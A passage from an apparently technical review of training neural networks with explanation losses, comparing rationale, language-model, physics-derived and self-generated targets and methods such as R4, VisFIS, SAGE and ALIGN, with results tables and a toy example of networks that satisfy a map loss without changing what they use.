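| 15% | Random | 90.1% | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| 15% | Lowest scores | 91.2% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| 50% | Random | 90.3% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 50% | Lowest scores | 90.6% | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| All | – | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |

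About 350 well-chosen rationales did as well as nearly 7,000. But accuracy fell as the share of examples with rationales rose from 5% to 50%. Joshi and colleagues call this counterintuitive and do not explain it. Each figure is an average of three runs. If chance caused the decline, it could also have caused some of the success at 5%.

A developer would also have struggled to find the best method in advance. On held-out SST sentences, random choice did best with 5% annotated, and choosing the sentences with the lowest scores was not the best method at any budget. Choosing the sentences on which the model was least confident was risky, since with 50% annotated, average accuracy on Movies fell to 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. On the template sentences, only full annotation improved on the unguided model.

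### Highlighting words or labelling more data

Annotators could instead spend their time labelling new examples. To compare the two, Joshi and colleagues timed crowd workers on 200 SST sentences. Labelling took 141 seconds per sentence, highlighting words took 110 seconds when the label was given, and doing both took 263 seconds. They then started from 1,000 labelled sentences and added as many labels, rationales or both as workers could produce in a given time.

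On unseen reviews, 30 minutes of highlighting gave about the same accuracy as 24 hours of labelling. At the measured speeds, that is 16 rationales compared with about 615 new labels. With 48 hours, labelling did better, whether or not the workers also highlighted words.

The comparison at 48 hours was not quite fair, because workers could highlight only the original 1,000 sentences. At 110 seconds each, that takes about 31 hours, so the rest of the time went unused. The published results for highlighting on contrast sets are the same at 24 and 48 hours.

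The benefit of the first few rationales is also uncertain. On the IMDb contrast sets, the model initially classified every version correctly for 71.8% of examples. This share was 73.8% with five rationales and 73.4% with 783, and the standard deviations ranged from 2 to 7 points. It reached 77.1% with 48 hours of labelling and 78.7% with 48 hours of both labelling and highlighting. Highlighting may be worth trying when time is short, but these results do not establish how many labels a rationale can replace.

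### Targets from a language model

A large language model can mark important words without any human work, but it may miss what a native speaker would notice. Rehman and colleagues cite a Hindi comment that translates as "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark." Their annotator marked the expressions for taking offence, dogs and barking. Three language models recognised "dogs" as offensive but missed the other two.

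*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes another problem, which arises when a task has many similar classes. Its classifier sorts short requests by what the user wants, such as setting an alarm or checking one. LIME, applied to the language model Llama-3-8B, tends to highlight words that fit the correct class. For a request to check an alarm, it may highlight "alarm", although "check" separates the two classes. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, an ordinary classifier most often confused the classes that shared the most LIME keywords.

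The proposed remedy, class-aware attribution priors (CAP), gives the language model the task instructions and the full list of classes. It then removes random sets of words and records the probability $p_i$ that the language model gives to the correct class each time. The word scores $a$ come from a linear fit:

$$\min_a \sum_i \left(-\frac{1}{\log p_i} - a\cdot m_i\right)^2 + \rho\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

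Here $m_i$ is 1 for each word kept and 0 for each word removed, and $\rho$ limits the size of the scores. The transformed probability is 0.43 when $p_i$ is 0.1, 9.5 when it is 0.9 and 99.5 when it is 0.99. The scores therefore depend mainly on versions of the text for which the language model is almost certain.

The experiments used squared error to match the integrated gradients of RoBERTa, a smaller language model, to four kinds of target. These were integrated gradients from an earlier RoBERTa model trained on labels alone, LIME scores, CAP scores, and a combination of all three. The table gives results with five training examples per class. The second figure in each cell is accuracy on sentences that GPT-4o altered by adding or substituting keywords from a similar class.

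| Target | HWU64 | Banking77 | Clinc150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% / 62.4% | 74.0% / 53.8% | 88.0% / 71.7% |
| Own integrated gradients | 77.0% / 65.8% | 79.1% / 56.6% | 89.6% / 72.3% |
| LIME | 77.1% / 67.0% | 78.5% / 57.0% | 89.2% / 74.5% |
| CAP | 76.6% / 66.3% | 78.8% / 57.2% | 89.2% / 73.4% |
| Combined | 79.1% / 70.6% | 78.6% / 58.1% | 89.7% / 74.7% |

The classifier's own map adds no outside knowledge, yet it gave the largest gain on ordinary Banking77 questions. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a general effect of the extra loss term rather than from Llama's knowledge. Training with random targets would have tested this, but the comparison does not include them.

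With all the Banking77 training data, the combined target raised ordinary accuracy only from 92.6% to 93.5%, but it raised accuracy on altered questions from 70.3% to 85.0%. That test favours CAP, because the researchers used CAP scores to find the keywords for the alterations.

### Targets from the classifier itself

A target taken from the classifier's own attributions requires only computing time, but it can reinforce a mistake. If the classifier already relies on a shortcut, its attribution map will highlight the shortcut, and the explanation loss will train the classifier to keep using it.

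Rehman and colleagues try to reduce this risk by starting with human rationales. They first train for three passes through the data with a loss that moves attention towards the highlighted words. In the second stage, they replace the rationales with the five words the model itself scores as most important, or the top half of the words in a short post. The explanation loss has a weight of 0.3 in the first stage and 0.6 or 0.7 in the second, and the task loss gets the rest.

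The second stage ranks words by feeding the model each single word, pair and triple from the post. The importance of each is the absolute difference between the model's output for it and the output for the whole post. As printed, this formula ranks words the wrong way round. If the hate score is 0.90 for the whole post, 0.85 for a slur alone and 0.10 for "the" alone, the slur gets an importance of 0.05 and "the" gets 0.80. The code may instead remove the words from the post, which would give a sensible ranking.

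The table gives accuracy for the network they chose for each language.

| Language | Labels only | With human rationales | With both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 86.0% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Hindi | 85.4% | 85.9% | 87.5% |
| English | 83.1% | 84.3% | 86.0% |

Each step improved accuracy in all three languages, but only by 0.6 to 1.7 points, and Rehman and colleagues do not mention repeated runs. The Hindi and English test sets each have roughly 900 posts, so a single accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 1.1 points.

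### Rationales that suffice for a prediction

A rationale is sufficient if a model can make its prediction from the highlighted words alone. Such rationales might seem to be the best training targets. To test this, Kamp and colleagues measured

$$\text{suff}(x) = p(y\mid x) - p(y\mid r)$$

where $x$ is the full text, $r$ is the highlighted words alone and $y$ is the correct label. A value near zero means that the other words add little.

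The experiments used 14 versions of six datasets and four transformers with 110 to 160 million parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. The explanation loss was the binary cross-entropy between the rationale and the attention weights in the last layer.

Guidance raised the average F1 in 27 of the 56 combinations. The clearest success was BERT's detection of arguments on topics absent from training, where F1 rose from 0.69 to about 0.79. On the same task, Pythia's F1 fell by 7%.

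Sufficiency did not predict these differences. For BERT, datasets with more sufficient rationales tended to benefit more, but the correlation of −0.49 was not significant ($p = 0.33$) and was based on only six datasets. For the other models, the correlations were weak or absent.

Kamp and colleagues found that predictions on individual examples were more often correct when $\text{suff}(x)$ was high, meaning that the rationale alone was not enough. This pattern follows partly from the formula, because if the difference exceeds 0.5, then $p(y\mid x)$ must also exceed 0.5, and the prediction is correct. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about which rationales make good targets.

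On HateXplain, they also compared combining annotators' highlights by union, which keeps every word that anyone marked, and by intersection, which keeps only the words that everyone marked. They conclude that the union is preferable because its ratio of guided to unguided F1 was mostly higher. The last column is that ratio multiplied by the unguided F1. Each cell lists the union first.

| Model | Unguided F1 | Ratio | Guided F1 |
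|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.660 / 0.673 | 1.01 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
| Pythia | 0.582 / 0.621 | 1.07 / 1.03 | 0.62 / 0.64 |
| ModernBERT | 0.499 / 0.547 | 1.22 / 1.14 | 0.61 / 0.62 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.542 / 0.541 | 1.02 / 1.02 | 0.55 / 0.55 |

The unguided models never use the highlights, so their two scores should differ only by chance. The union's ratios are higher because its unguided scores are lower. The guided models did about equally well with either target.

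### Targets computed from physics

In some scientific tasks, theory can supply the target. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, trained a network to locate the tip of a crack in a metal sheet from measurements of how the surface moves under load. An ordinary network relied mainly on the path of the crack, where the measurements contain errors. Theory says that stress is concentrated around the tip:

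$$\sigma_{ij}(r,\theta)=\sum_n r^{\frac n2-1}\big(A_n f_{I,ij}(\theta,n)+B_n f_{II,ij}(\theta,n)\big)$$

Here $r$ and $\theta$ give the distance and direction from the tip, and $f_I$ and $f_{II}$ are known functions. Talies and colleagues fitted the coefficients $A_n$ and $B_n$ to the measured movements and calculated the overall stress at each point. They made one target that was 1 where stress was high and 0 elsewhere, and another that faded gradually.

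This requires no annotators, but it requires a theory that matches the task, and Talies and colleagues acknowledge that such theories are hard to find. The theory also describes where stress is high, which may not be where a network can best find the tip.

Unusually, they also trained with deliberately misleading targets. One was a square in the bottom-right corner, and the other highlighted both right-hand corners. They trained ten networks with each target and ten without guidance, using Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) and a loss based on cosine similarity. Reliability is the share of test measurements, from the dataset least like the training data, for which the network marks exactly one connected region. A lower deletion score indicates greater faithfulness.

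| Target | Validation loss | Reliability | Deletion score before / after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, yes or no | 0.67 | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0.51 / 0.36 |
| Stress, graded | 0.67 | 0.67 ± 0.28 | 0.47 / 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.47 / 0.59 |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 0.85 ± 0.08 | 0.52 / 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 ± 0.12 | 0.60 / 0.60 |

The stress targets gave significantly lower validation loss than the misleading ones, so the content of the target mattered. But the graded target had the lowest reliability of all, even though it came from the same theory as the best target. Reliability is a limited measure, because a single region in the wrong place counts as a success.

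### When useful evidence lies outside the mask

Annotators mark what they would point to, which may not be everything a good model should use. Doctors recognise an enlarged heart by comparing its width with the width of the chest, but a box around the heart leaves out the chest wall. A loss that penalises the model for relying on anything outside the box would discourage it from making that comparison.

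Good predictions after training on a bad target do not show that the target did no harm. Talies and colleagues' networks matched the misleading targets less closely than the physical ones, and their validation loss was no worse than without guidance. This partly supports the common argument that the explanation loss is only a soft penalty, so the model can keep using the chest wall if this improves its predictions enough. However, the maps became less faithful, with the deletion score for the one-corner target rising from 0.47 to 0.59.

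Because the penalty is soft, it can also leave shortcuts in place. If a metal tag on the X-ray predicts the disease in the training data, ignoring the tag raises the task loss too. The penalty applies to the tag and the chest wall alike, so a developer who lowers $\lambda$ to preserve useful context may also preserve the shortcut. A developer who already knows about the tag can avoid this conflict by marking only the tag as irrelevant, as Ross and colleagues' mask allows.

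## Alternatives to matching one attribution map

The losses described so far compare one attribution map with one target. An input gradient or a Grad-CAM map describes the network's response at a single input, usually for a single class, and does not show what happens when part of the image is removed. Researchers have designed other losses to address these limits, some of which use no human target.

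### Penalising the largest gradient nearby

Because the standard gradient penalty constrains a network only at the training examples, Ghitu and colleagues penalise the largest gradient that they can find by changing the marked inputs:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert<\epsilon}\ \big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi)\big\rVert_2$$

The mask $m$ is 1 on inputs marked irrelevant, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change $\xi$. The method is called R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons".

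The function $s(x) = 1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, used earlier to illustrate saturation, shows the difference. The standard penalty is zero at $x=2$, but with $\epsilon = 1.5$ the inner maximisation covers every value from 0.5 to 3.5, including those below 1, where the gradient is 1.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical in a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues use three approximations:

- **Rand-R4** tries several random changes and keeps the worst result. In the example, one draw in six lands below 1, so five draws would miss the problem 40% of the time.
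- **Adv-R4** starts at the training example and repeatedly moves the marked inputs in the direction that changes the gradient most. It can get stuck. Around $x=2$ the gradient is constant, so the search has no direction to follow.
- **Cert-R4** passes a lower and an upper limit through each layer instead of a single value. In the example, $1-x$ lies between −2.5 and 0.5, so the slope of the ReLU, and hence the gradient, lies between 0 and 1. The upper limit is exact here, but in deeper networks it is usually too high.

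The printed approximations do not quite match the objective. All three measure how far the gradient differs from its value at the training example, not how large it is. If a model computes $3x_1 + 3x_2$ and input 2 is the shortcut, the gradient on input 2 is 3 everywhere. The objective penalises that gradient, but the printed approximations give a penalty of zero. The code may add the gradient at the example.

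Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 on six datasets, including Decoy IMDB, a set of film reviews. They put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one, then inserted one of the two at random in each test review. The table gives average accuracy over groups of test examples, followed by accuracy on the worst group. In the table, Heo and colleagues' method, which limits how much the output can change with the marked inputs, is combined with the gradient penalty.

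| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy skin images | Skin lesions | Plants | Decoy IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.9 / 22.4 | 50.3 / 48.4 | 82.0 / 51.7 | 70.8 / 52.5 | 50.0 / 0.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 92.2 / 85.4 | 68.4 / 68.3 | 72.5 / 63.0 | 74.5 / 64.8 | 71.4 / 64.7 |
| Heo and colleagues, with penalty | 93.1 / 88.1 | 70.2 / 70.1 | 83.3 / 70.9 | 76.5 / 76.0 | – |
| Rand-R4 | 93.3 / 88.9 | 71.1 / 69.5 | 87.3 / 78.2 | 67.2 / 66.5 | 78.2 / 74.0 |
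| Adv-R4 | 93.5 / 89.5 | 72.3 / 70.5 | 85.7 / 66.7 | 79.6 / 79.2 | 86.8 / 83.0 |
| Cert-R4 | 97.0 / 94.7 | 78.2 / 78.1 | 85.4 / 71.5 | 82.7 / 82.3 | – |

Cert-R4 did best on the plant dataset and on the two image datasets with added decoys. On the skin lesion dataset, its worst-group accuracy was about the same as that of Heo and colleagues' method. There are no Cert-R4 results for text or for Salient ImageNet, where the researchers fine-tuned a larger pretrained network.

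The worst-group figures may look better than they should. On the plants, Rand-R4's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 29 points, yet its mean was only 0.8 points below the average over groups. A gap that small is hardly possible with so much variation if the worst group is picked separately in each run. Ghitu and colleagues probably averaged each group's accuracy over the runs first and then took the lowest average, which can hide runs in which one group did badly.

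They also report that R4 works when only 20% of the training examples have masks. On Decoy MNIST, Cert-R4's worst-group accuracy hardly changed until they had removed all the masks, while it fell quickly for the gradient penalty and Heo and colleagues' method. Decoy MNIST is an easy case because every image has the same kind of swatch in one of four corners, so a few masks are enough to show the pattern. The skin lesion dataset is a more natural example, and fewer than half of its images have masks.

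Errors in the masks mattered more than missing masks. Enlarging the masks did the most harm, because it also penalised the network for using the object, while shrinking them had little effect. For boxes drawn around the object, enlarging is safe, as Rao and colleagues showed. Ghitu and colleagues also warn that if the data contain several shortcuts, suppressing the marked ones can make the network rely more on the rest.

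### Comparing the maps of two classes

A map for "coat" shows what supports "coat", but the prediction also depends on what supports the alternative. *Divisive Decisions* tests three losses for tasks with two classes, all of which use both maps. Let $t$ be the class activation map for the correct class, $f$ the map for the wrong class and $h$ the human map. A hat means min-max normalisation. To the task loss, the three methods add

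$$\text{Difference:}\quad \text{MSE}\big(\hat h,\ \widehat{t-f}\big)$$

$$\text{Per-class:}\quad \text{MSE}(\hat h,\hat t) + \text{MSE}(1-\hat h,\hat f)$$

$$\text{Contrast:}\quad \text{MSE}(\hat h,\hat t) + \text{MSE}(1-\hat t,\hat f)$$

The baseline uses only $\text{MSE}(\hat h,\hat t)$. The contrast loss is meant to keep the two maps different even where the correct-class map does not match the human one.

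For this kind of map, $t-f$ equals the map of the difference between the two logits. The difference loss therefore tests the same choice as Faruqui and Dubey's comparison of $z_1-z_0$ with $z_1$ alone, but with ten training runs per method. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Baseline | Difference | Per-class | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 0.866 | 0.857 | 0.856 | 0.855 |
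| Fake irises | 0.786 | 0.770 | 0.752 | 0.790 |
| Synthetic faces | 0.602 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.609 |

On faces, the difference and per-class losses gave a clear gain, but only on images from the StyleGAN family of generators, one of which had supplied training images. The difference loss raised the AUC from 0.713 to 0.804 for StyleGAN2 but lowered it from 0.376 to 0.348 for StarGAN, an unrelated generator. On chest X-rays, all three losses did slightly worse than the baseline, by more than the variation between runs would explain. The contrast loss improved detection of all seven kinds of fake iris, but never by more than 0.006.

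Min-max normalisation can hide a contribution from outside the mask. Suppose the difference map over two coat cells, a red square and a background cell is (5, 5, 3, 3). After normalisation it is (1, 1, 0, 0), a perfect match with the mask, although the square still adds 3 to the score for "coat". The per-class loss has a target for the wrong class that is bright everywhere outside the mask, so it rewards a network for treating the square as evidence against "coat", when the network should ignore it. The method also needs exactly one wrong class, and it is not obvious which maps to contrast when there are more.

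### Training on masked inputs

A developer can also test whether the network relies on the square by hiding the square and looking at the output, instead of using a map. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined this idea with map-based losses for visual question answering, where a network answers questions about a picture. An object detector first turns the picture into a set of boxes, each described by a vector. To hide a box, *VisFIS* replaces its vector with one of all −1s.

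Let $x_e$ be the input with only the important boxes left, $x_u$ the input with only the unimportant ones, and $\tilde e$ the network's attribution map over boxes. The four objectives are

$$L_{\text{suff}} = \text{CE}\big(f(x_e),\,y\big) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{unc}} = \text{KL}\big(\text{uniform}\,\Vert\, f(x_u)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \lVert \tilde e_u\rVert_1 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{align}} = -\cos(e,\tilde e)$$

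The sufficiency term trains the model to give the right answer from the important boxes alone. The uncertainty term trains it to give all answers equal probability when those boxes are missing. Both terms use altered inputs and no attribution map. The invariance and alignment terms constrain the attribution map on unaltered inputs. Invariance pushes the scores of unimportant boxes, $\tilde e_u$, towards zero, much like the standard gradient penalty, and alignment matches the whole map to the human scores $e$. (The paper omits the minus sign from the alignment term, but minimising the term as printed would drive the maps apart.) The full loss, VisFIS, adds all four terms to the task loss with separate weights. After trying several attribution methods, Ying and colleagues chose the plain input gradient.

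They tested it on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact masks for the objects each question is about. In the out-of-distribution test, the mix of question types differed from training. The last three columns of the table show the network's accuracy when given only important boxes, its average confidence when given only unimportant ones (lower is better), and the rank correlation between its map and the human map, times 100.

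| Objective | Accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Accuracy, important only | Confidence, unimportant only | Map agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4% | 36.8% | 48.8% | 55.2% | 28.8 |
| Sufficiency | 71.9% | 40.9% | 76.9% | 81.4% | 16.3 |
| Uncertainty | 71.3% | 38.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 8.6 |
| Invariance | 71.4% | 38.9% | 45.3% | 71.4% | 28.6 |
| Alignment | 72.0% | 41.6% | 61.2% | 64.2% | 37.2 |
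| All four | 72.8% | 43.8% | 76.7% | 43.6% | 22.7 |

The four objectives together raised out-of-distribution accuracy by 7.0 points. Part of this gain requires no annotation, because hiding random boxes and keeping the label already gave 39.1%. But the human annotations also mattered, because accuracy fell to 33.3%, below the unguided network, when Ying and colleagues trained VisFIS with random importance scores. This control was necessary because earlier methods for the same task had improved accuracy even with random annotations.

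VisFIS also raised out-of-distribution accuracy on two datasets of real photographs, from 31.8% to 34.9% on GQA and from 28.8% to 31.2% on VQA-HAT. With LXMERT, a stronger pretrained network, the gain on CLEVR-XAI was only 1.1 points.

The uncertainty row shows the main weakness of masked inputs. A network trained with this objective alone became uncertain about any picture with hidden boxes, and its accuracy on the important boxes fell to 10.8%. It had apparently learned to treat a vector of −1s as a signal not to answer. Sufficiency has the opposite side effect and makes the network confident even when the evidence is missing. Using both objectives reduces these side effects, but the network can still behave differently on masked pictures than on ordinary ones.

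The best network's maps were also less plausible than the unguided network's, scoring 22.7 compared with 28.8. To see when plausibility matters, Ying and colleagues sorted four million test predictions by the faithfulness of their maps. Among the most faithful maps, predictions were correct about 90% of the time when the map agreed fully with the human one and about 12.5% when it agreed least. Among unfaithful maps, agreement had almost no relation to accuracy. This is a correlation, but it fits the view that a plausible map suggests a correct prediction only if the map is also faithful.

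The masked-input tests did not improve predictions of performance on new data. Across the models, ordinary test accuracy had a correlation of 0.863 with out-of-distribution accuracy. Adding three such tests, for sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance, lowered the correlation to 0.852.

### Searching for decisive regions

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, also hide parts of the image, but they let a search decide which parts. They divide each image into 50 regions and score a set of regions $S$ by

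$$F(S) = p(y\mid x_S) + 1 - p(y\mid x_{\text{rest}})$$

where $x_S$ shows only those regions and $x_{\text{rest}}$ shows everything else. The score is high if the regions are enough for the prediction and the rest of the image is not. A greedy search adds one region at a time, always the one that raises $F$ most, until the network's confidence in the selected regions passes 0.8 or it has chosen ten.

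Two losses then act on the ranking $v_1, v_2, \dots$:

$$L_{\text{dev}} = F(\{v_1\})\ \text{ if } v_1 \text{ lies outside the human mask, otherwise } 0$$

$$L_{\text{red}} = \sum_{r\ge2,\ v_r\text{ outside}}\max\big(0,\ F(S_r)-F(S_{r-1})\big)$$

The deviation loss penalises the top region if it falls outside the mask. The redundancy loss penalises each later region outside the mask by the amount it adds to the score when combined with the regions before it.

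Suppose the network gives "coat" a probability of 0.7 from the red square alone and 0.4 from the rest of the image. Then $F$ is 0.7 + (1 − 0.4) = 1.3. If the square ranks first, the deviation loss is 1.3, and training reduces it by lowering the first probability and raising the second. This is close to VisFIS's uncertainty and sufficiency objectives, except that the search picks out the part of the background that matters, and only the regions it selects are penalized.

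The redundancy loss is less precise because Chen and colleagues treat $F(S_{r-1})$ as a constant during backpropagation. If the collar ranks first and the square second, the update lowers the score of the collar and square together, not just the square's contribution, so it can also weaken the response to the collar.

They apply both losses every tenth training step, and only to examples the network already classifies correctly with confidence above 0.75. Even so, an epoch took 1.8 to 10.9 times as long as an epoch of ordinary fine-tuning. The ablation uses Saliency-Bench, a set of everyday photographs with object masks. The second figure in each cell is the share of images in which the top attribution falls on the object.

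| Losses | CLIP | ViT | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 60.8% / 45.7% | 51.5% / 49.3% | 40.6% / 45.3% |
| With deviation | 65.3% / 46.6% | 53.6% / 48.1% | 55.4% / 54.7% |
| With deviation and redundancy | 65.5% / 47.3% | 56.9% / 50.3% | 55.9% / 56.0% |

The deviation loss produced most of the accuracy gain, except on ViT, where the redundancy loss added more. Chen and colleagues did not test the redundancy loss alone. The accuracies appear to come from a single run, because those for the unguided networks differ from the three-run averages elsewhere in the paper.

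The gradient penalty produced nearly the same large jump for ResNet-101 as the search-based method, reaching 55.7% against 55.9% when averaged over three runs. A more informative comparison gives the same masks to methods with no explanation loss. One removes the background at random, and another, Mixed-Rand, pastes the object onto the background of a different image. On Saliency-Bench, Mixed-Rand and the search-based method both averaged 59.8% over the three networks. On ImageNet-S, which has 919 categories, the search-based method led by 2.4 to 2.5 points on two networks and trailed on CLIP.

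Chen and colleagues also trained an AI agent that operates phone apps by tapping on the screen, using a box around the correct button as the explanation target. Successful taps rose from 84.6% to 89.2%. These percentages would fit a test set of 65 tasks, which would make the difference three taps, and each figure comes from a single training run. They caution that overlap between the attributed regions and the mask does not prove that the network relies on the object.

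### Comparing embeddings

Crum and Czajka (2025), in *SAGE*, avoid attribution maps entirely. They use the human map to make three blurred copies of each image. One keeps the important parts sharp and blurs the rest, one blurs only the important parts, and one is blurred all over. The network turns the original and the copies into embeddings, the lists of numbers that feed its final layer, which can be written $z$, $z_{\text{keep}}$, $z_{\text{lose}}$ and $z_{\text{all}}$. With $d$ for cosine distance, the main loss is

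$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\ d(z,z_{\text{keep}}) - d(z,z_{\text{lose}}) + d(z,z_{\text{all}})\big)$$

If the three distances are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.25, the loss is 0.10. Training lowers the loss by moving the original closer to the copy that keeps the important parts and further from the copy that loses them. A second term moves the fully blurred copy closer to the copy that loses the important parts and further from the copy that keeps them. Another term encourages the model to give similar probabilities for the original and the copy that keeps the important parts, and for the fully blurred copy and the copy that loses them.

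The tasks were again fake irises, synthetic faces and chest X-rays. For the control in the last row of the table, Crum and Czajka reversed the human maps to mark the unimportant parts of each image.

| Training (ResNet-50, AUC) | Irises | Faces | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.878 | 0.487 | 0.832 |
| Matching a class activation map | 0.886 | 0.531 | 0.840 |
| SAGE | 0.945 | 0.587 | 0.850 |
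| SAGE with reversed maps | 0.906 | 0.577 | 0.836 |

SAGE did best on all three tasks with this network, though with DenseNet-121 the map-matching loss was better on faces and chest X-rays. The drop with reversed maps is evidence that the guidance works, as Crum and Czajka argue, but part of the gain does not depend on it. About 40% of the improvement on irises and 90% of that on faces remained when the maps pointed to the wrong places. Adding blurred copies to the training data doesn't by itself explain the remaining gain, since an earlier method that did so scored below the unguided network on every task.

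The blur limits what SAGE can correct. It averages over windows of seven by seven pixels, which removes fine texture but barely changes the colour of a large patch. A network that identifies coats by a large red square would give nearly the same embedding for all four versions of the picture, so every distance, and therefore the loss, would be close to zero. Crum and Czajka suggest that the blur also contributes to the weak results on faces, because it removes the fine traces that image generators leave outside the parts that people mark.

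### Training without a target

All the methods above need someone to mark the images. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, use the network's own gradients instead. At each step they rank the inputs by gradient, replace the $k$ lowest with random values to make a masked copy $\tilde x$, and minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

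The network learns to give the same output whatever the low-ranked inputs contain, so the gradients for those inputs shrink and the maps become cleaner. On MNIST, removing the highest-ranked pixels reduced accuracy faster after this training than after ordinary training, for every gradient-based attribution method tested. On CIFAR-10, each epoch took 75 seconds instead of 24.

The method is designed to make maps clearer, not to make the network use better evidence, and it can reinforce a shortcut. If the red square has the largest gradient, the masked copy keeps the square and scrambles parts of the coat. The added term then trains the network to recognise a coat from what remains, including the square.

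Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action*, presented a more elaborate method, ALIGN, at the AAAI conference in 2026. A second, smaller network, the masker, learns to draw a mask $M(x)$ for each image. Its main loss is

$$\big(f_y(x\odot M) - f_y(x\odot(1-M)) - 1\big)^2$$

which is smallest when the classifier is certain of the correct class from the masked part and gives it no chance from the rest. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier then trains on the labels, on BCE between its Grad-CAM map and the mask, and on a term that encourages consistent maps for blends of two images from the same class. The two networks take turns, after a warm-up in which only the classifier trains.

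Hong and colleagues trained models on each of four photo collections in turn and tested them on the other three. ALIGN was the most accurate of the five methods in 8 of the 12 combinations, but less accurate than ordinary training in the other 4. Its average accuracy over all 12 was 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training and 63.4% for saliency guided training. Hong and colleagues report no repeated runs for these tests.

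They also trained with fixed masks in place of the learned one, and tested on held-out images from the same source as the training data. Masks from Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines objects, gave lower accuracy than no explanation loss on six of eight datasets. Using each pixel's brightness as the target, which carries little information about the object, gave higher accuracy than the Segment Anything masks on six of the eight. The learned masks did better than both on all eight, though on one dataset they beat brightness by only 0.01 points. Tailoring the mask to the task therefore seems to help.

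But the masker learns what matters from the classifier, so ALIGN shares the risk of any target taken from the classifier. If the classifier learns to rely on the red square during the warm-up, the square is an ideal mask, because it is small, smooth and sufficient for the prediction. Hong and colleagues' theoretical argument for better generalisation assumes that the mask already separates the object from the background.

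Methods without an explanation target can reduce a network's dependence on weak, scattered cues, which may help when those cues change in new data. However, they cannot distinguish a shortcut from intended evidence that predicts the label equally well.

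## How a model can meet the explanation loss without changing what it uses

A human target adds information about which of two equally predictive cues a model should use, but it acts only through the attribution map. The case for training on maps therefore rests on three claims:

1. The attribution map shows what the model's output depends on.
2. Training that changes the map therefore changes what the output depends on.
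3. A model that depends on the evidence people mark will do better on new kinds of data.

Faithfulness tests on ordinary models can support the first claim, but the second does not follow from it, because those models' training did not optimise the map. An explanation loss falls whenever a weight change brings the map closer to its target, even if the output still depends on each input as it did before. The argument works only if the map stays faithful while training optimises it.

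### A network with two words

Suppose a small network reads two words in a positive film review, "moving" and the name of an admired director. Each word has a number, 1 for "moving" and 3 for the name. The lower layer replaces each number with a weighted average of both. The top layer's attention then averages the results into a score $s$, and the probability of a positive review is $\sigma(s)$. An annotator highlighted only "moving", so the target for the top-layer attention is 1 on "moving" and 0 on the name.

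| Network | Top-layer attention ("moving" / name) | What "moving" takes in from the lower layer | Score | Cross-entropy | Absolute error of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before guidance | 0.2 / 0.8 | Only itself | 2.6 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Intended solution | 1 / 0 | Only itself | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Evasive solution | 1 / 0 | 0.2 of itself, 0.8 of the name | 2.6 | 0.07 | 0 |

The evasive solution has the lowest total loss for any positive $\lambda$. It computes the same mixture of the two words as the original network, so both give the same score on every review. If a positive review names a director whose number is −3, both of these networks give it −2.2 and misclassify it, while the intended network still gives it 1.

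The lower layer can reproduce any mixture of the two words in this way, so a loss on top-layer attention doesn't limit how much the network uses the name. If we ignore its allowance for each word's own vector, attention rollout gives the evasive network 0.2 and 0.8, so the explanation loss stays at 0.8. A real network could also lower its task loss by responding more strongly to "moving", so evasion isn't inevitable.

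### Inspecting models with other attribution methods

Earlier studies of text had mostly checked whether guidance improved the map it optimised. Ferreira and colleagues also inspected each model with attribution methods that were not used in its training.

They fine-tuned BigBird-RoBERTa on SST-2, the two-class version of the SST sentences, with 15 random seeds for each set-up. They guided top-layer attention, attention rollout or input × gradient, using absolute error and $\lambda = 1$. They also inspected the models with ALTI and DecompX, which trace each word's contribution through all the layers. DecompX can include or leave out the final classification layers (the "head"). Plausibility is the AUC, given here as the percentage probability that a highlighted word scores higher than an unhighlighted one. Random scores would give 50.

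Guiding top-layer attention raised the plausibility of that layer's attention map from 35.6 to 78.6. The plausibility of DecompX with the head was 58.4 with guidance and 58.5 without, and the scores for input × gradient and rollout did not change either. When Ferreira and colleagues examined each layer, only the top layer's map had become more plausible. They conclude that the models' use of other words was hidden in the lower layers, as it is in the evasive network.

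ALTI is a partial exception. Its plausibility rose from 59.0 to 64.5, an increase of nearly six times the standard error of the difference, which is unlikely to be chance. Guidance may have slightly changed what the models rely on, but DecompX, which covers more of the network's components, shows no sign of it.

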